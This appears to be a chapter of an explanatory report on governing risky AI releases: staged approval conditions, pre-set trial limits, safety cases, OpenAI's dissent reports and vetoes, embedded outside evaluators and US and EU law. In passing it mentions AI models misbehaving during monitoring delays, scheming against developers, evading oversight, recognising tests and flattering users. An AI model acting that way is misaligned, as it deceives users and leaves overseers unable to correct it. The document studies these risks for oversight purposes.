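| During training | What the model could reach if its isolation failed | Supplier's training team | Supplier's security team | Safety case for the training run | The isolation passes its tests and no alert is unanswered |
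| Before staff use it | FMEA and STPA of the whole system | Supplier and hospital together | A safety engineer from outside both | Tables of failures and unsafe commands | Every severe failure has a tested control |
| Before release | Trials with nurses, and misuse tests | Hospital's project team | An outside evaluator and a doctor | Safety case and list of residual risks | The system meets every limit, and a named executive accepts the residual risk in writing |
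| Limited release | Comparison of forecast and actual failures | Project team and nurses | The same outside evaluator | Monthly report | Failure rates stay within the limits for three months |
| Full release | Incidents, complaints and changes | Hospital's operations staff | An auditor | Incident log and revised safety case | The team repeats the analysis after each change or new hazard |

None of the reviewers should report to the person responsible for the launch date. The conditions also put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, because the assistant stays at its current stage unless someone signs the list of residual risks.

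NASA reversed the burden of proof the night before it launched Challenger. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the official inquiry that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe.

OpenAI requires staff to clear a serious alert within 30 minutes or pause the work, which puts the burden on those who want to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the alert may take up to 30 minutes to arrive, so a model could misbehave for an hour before anyone has to stop it. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers, which gives a company short of computing power a standing reason to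 monitor less.

Stopping is easiest before training, when the supplier can still change the plan. If the receptionist doesn't mention the shared mailbox until a week before launch, the supplier may have to discard months of work. Companies can sometimes save part of that work. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to train new models from the one underlying GPT-6.1 Astra after it shelved the release.

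### Fixing the limits before the results

People who already know a result can usually find a reason to accept it. Suppose the hospital will launch only if the assistant and the nurse together miss none of 3,000 urgent messages in a trial. If they really miss 2 in 1,000, they have about a 0.25 per cent chance of passing. But if the team reviews the misses afterwards and finds a good excuse to exclude four in five, such as a message that was hard to read, the chance rises to 30 per cent. Each excuse may sound reasonable, but if the trial passes, the hospital will launch a system that misses twice as many emergencies as it meant to allow.

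Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean trial is 5 per cent. If the supplier can make a trivial change and try again with new messages, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean trial in ten attempts. Before the trial begins, the team should therefore write down the limit, which messages count, how many attempts are allowed and who decides borderline cases.

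A developer needs some way to correct a badly chosen limit. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, just as early evidence suggested that Astra might cross the highest danger level for hacking. It also announced stricter security measures, but a company under pressure to launch could use such a rewrite to relax its rules. One safeguard would be to apply stricter limits at once and looser ones only to the next system.

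Developers also find it harder to respect a limit that competitors don't share. OpenAI later called for common thresholds, at which every leading developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or how to pass it, so developers could still settle those details after seeing the results.

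### Claim, argument and evidence

In a safety case, an argument connects the evidence to a claim that the system is acceptably safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, limit that claim to a given context. Part of the hospital's safety case might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On ordinary weekdays, the assistant and the nurse together miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages |
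| Evidence | They missed none of 3,000 urgent messages in a trial |
| Argument | By the rule of three, a clean result on 3,000 independent cases makes a higher rate unlikely, and the messages and the nurse's workload were typical of a weekday |

The claim could be false even if all the evidence in this table is accurate. The nurses may have known about the trial and read more carefully than usual, or the messages may have come from June, when few patients have flu. Either would be a flaw in the argument that links the evidence to the claim. If a report gave only the result, "0 of 3,000", readers would have to supply that argument themselves, and they might not notice how much it assumes.

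This safety case depends on the context as much as on the number, so it no longer applies if the hospital starts using the assistant at weekends, when one nurse covers two departments.

### When the authors look for confirmation

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Requiring a safety case can therefore make confirmation bias part of the official procedure.

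One of the best-known examples is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people preparing the safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had accepted the conclusion before doing the analysis, much as NASA's reviewers did with the eroded O-rings.

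Defenders of safety cases can reply that a company could assign someone else to prove the case wrong. At the hospital, that person would ask whether the nurses knew about the trial and look for groups of patients missing from it. Confirmation bias would then help the hospital, because a reviewer who expects to find a flaw will search hard for one.

Independence alone isn't enough. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer also needs time, access to the evidence and pay that doesn't depend on the findings.

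The hospital could test its reviewer by planting ten mistakes in a copy of the safety case. A reviewer who finds six of them, along with three real mistakes, is catching about 60 per cent. That suggests the safety case contains about five real mistakes, two of them not yet found. Real mistakes are probably harder to spot than planted ones, which would make this estimate too low.

### OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes

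*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026. Once the safety case for a training run is ready, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a "dissent report" with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and the head or a vice-president of research, then review the safety case, and any one of them can stop the run.

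A veto stops more dangerous runs than a majority vote. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous run. They will stop it 87.5 per cent of the time if one objection is enough, but only 50 per cent of the time if they need a majority. Vetoes also stop more harmless runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, a single veto will stop 27 per cent of safe runs, compared with about 3 per cent under majority voting. In practice the reviewers' judgements won't be independent, since they work for the same company and read the same documents.

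Under OpenAI's proposals, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, a senior leader answers personally for each training run's safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new software flaw. OpenAI also wants to limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested.

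The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal use and public release. The vetoes would not have applied when OpenAI decided to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, but outsiders can't yet tell whether a dissent report has ever changed a decision.

### Whether people will use the procedure

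A record of dissent should state the objection, what evidence would settle it, who has to answer and by when. The answer should also address the danger. When the two OpenAI employees complained about monitoring, executives responded by citing the schedule. A better rule would have delayed the tests until an executive explained in writing why the existing monitoring was sufficient.

Employees also have to feel safe using the procedure. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI's research leaders said the company had found a significant breach of trust and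 had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

Outsiders don't have enough evidence to decide who is right. Other employees face the same uncertainty, and someone who can't tell which conversations are permitted may avoid them all. Written permission helps. Anthropic, for example, has said that its employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the architecture of its models.

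OpenAI has also introduced a process that lets any employee report a suspected safety incident. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The process covers problems that have already occurred. The two employees who complained about monitoring were predicting a problem, so they would still have needed a way to object beforehand.

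### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies, worried about trade secrets, then sought strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

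Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with its four evaluators on 16 November. The terms vary considerably, as these three examples from NDTV and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show:

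| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, test results and safety case documents |
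| Length | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer study intended for 2027 |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

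thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI's evaluators have no access to its internal chat, can talk only to certain people, and won't check whether the company follows its own safety procedures. That last omission is the most serious for preventing a bad release. Transluce will see safety case documents, for instance, but its task is to judge the tests, so it might never learn that a manager had ignored a dissent report.

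Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it can publish. Faculty, the first evaluator that Anthropic named, is an AI business owned by Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can do this work, so excluding every firm with a commercial interest would be difficult.

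The reported terms cover what evaluators may see and publish. A company could still release a system that its evaluator had criticised, but the public would know about the criticism.

### Releasing a system gradually

Developers often release a system to a small group before everyone else, because some failures appear only in use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 10,000. A test of 3,000 conversations has only a 26 per cent chance of including such a case. If a service with 500 million users gives the chatbot to 1 per cent of them, and each has one conversation, about 500 people will receive the dangerous advice. Those cases are ample evidence of a fault, but a release to all users would have given the same advice to about 50,000 people.

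Some failures also take months to develop, such as the nurse's habit of skimming drafts, and a test before launch would show them only if it ran for months too.

The objection is that the first users bear the risk. The 500 people who received dangerous advice were useful to the developer, but most probably didn't know they were part of a test. A hospital that tried a new drug on patients would have to ask for their consent and decide beforehand when to stop the trial. A developer could also ask for volunteers and decide beforehand when to stop, though keen volunteers may not resemble ordinary users.

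Gradual release is easiest to defend for failures that are mild, reversible and quick to show up, such as confusing replies or double bookings. Developers also have to measure the right thing during the release. OpenAI tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group first, but mainly learned that people liked it.

The objection is stronger when a single failure can do great or permanent harm. If one user in a million would use a model to attack a hospital's computers, releasing it to a random 1 per cent of 500 million users would still give it to about five attackers. Limiting a dangerous ability to users the developer has checked would help more. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), an OpenAI policy statement, describes a limited period in which defenders can use such models to strengthen their systems before attackers have them. That is an argument for releasing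 hacking tools to selected defenders first. Gradual release offers little protection for a model that people can download, because the developer can't recall it.

### What the law requires

European and American rules already require some of this analysis, but leave much of it to the companies. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks before they put a model on the market and to report the results to the EU's AI Office. With some exceptions, they must also use independent evaluators. The act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Signing is voluntary, and a company can try to show in another way that it complies with the act.

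California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but they don't have to involve any. Jackson and colleagues note that both the European rules and SB 53 leave the method of risk assessment largely undefined, so a company could comply with either after a workshop that missed most of the hazards.

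New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Provisions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million (Lawfare). A small company with a dangerous model could therefore be exempt from those provisions.

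Models that stay inside a company are another gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, covers models that it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might evade oversight. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

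Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as transparency bills. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now says transparency isn't enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and a government agency that can block a release, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's Lehane endorsed four California bills then awaiting the governor's decision, including SB 813, which would create a process for approving independent assessors, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors.

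### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework included a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A new version that took effect that day dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

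A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and its less careful rivals continue, the rivals may build the dangerous system first. But that was equally true when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise to pause is needed most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. The change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. It isn't evidence that companies secretly break their commitments, because Anthropic announced the new rule openly.

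The new condition would also work badly if every company adopted it. When three developers are close together, none has a significant lead, so none would pause, even if all three believed their safeguards were inadequate. A shared rule could solve this. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027. Unless a law backs those standards, each company will still be able to leave.
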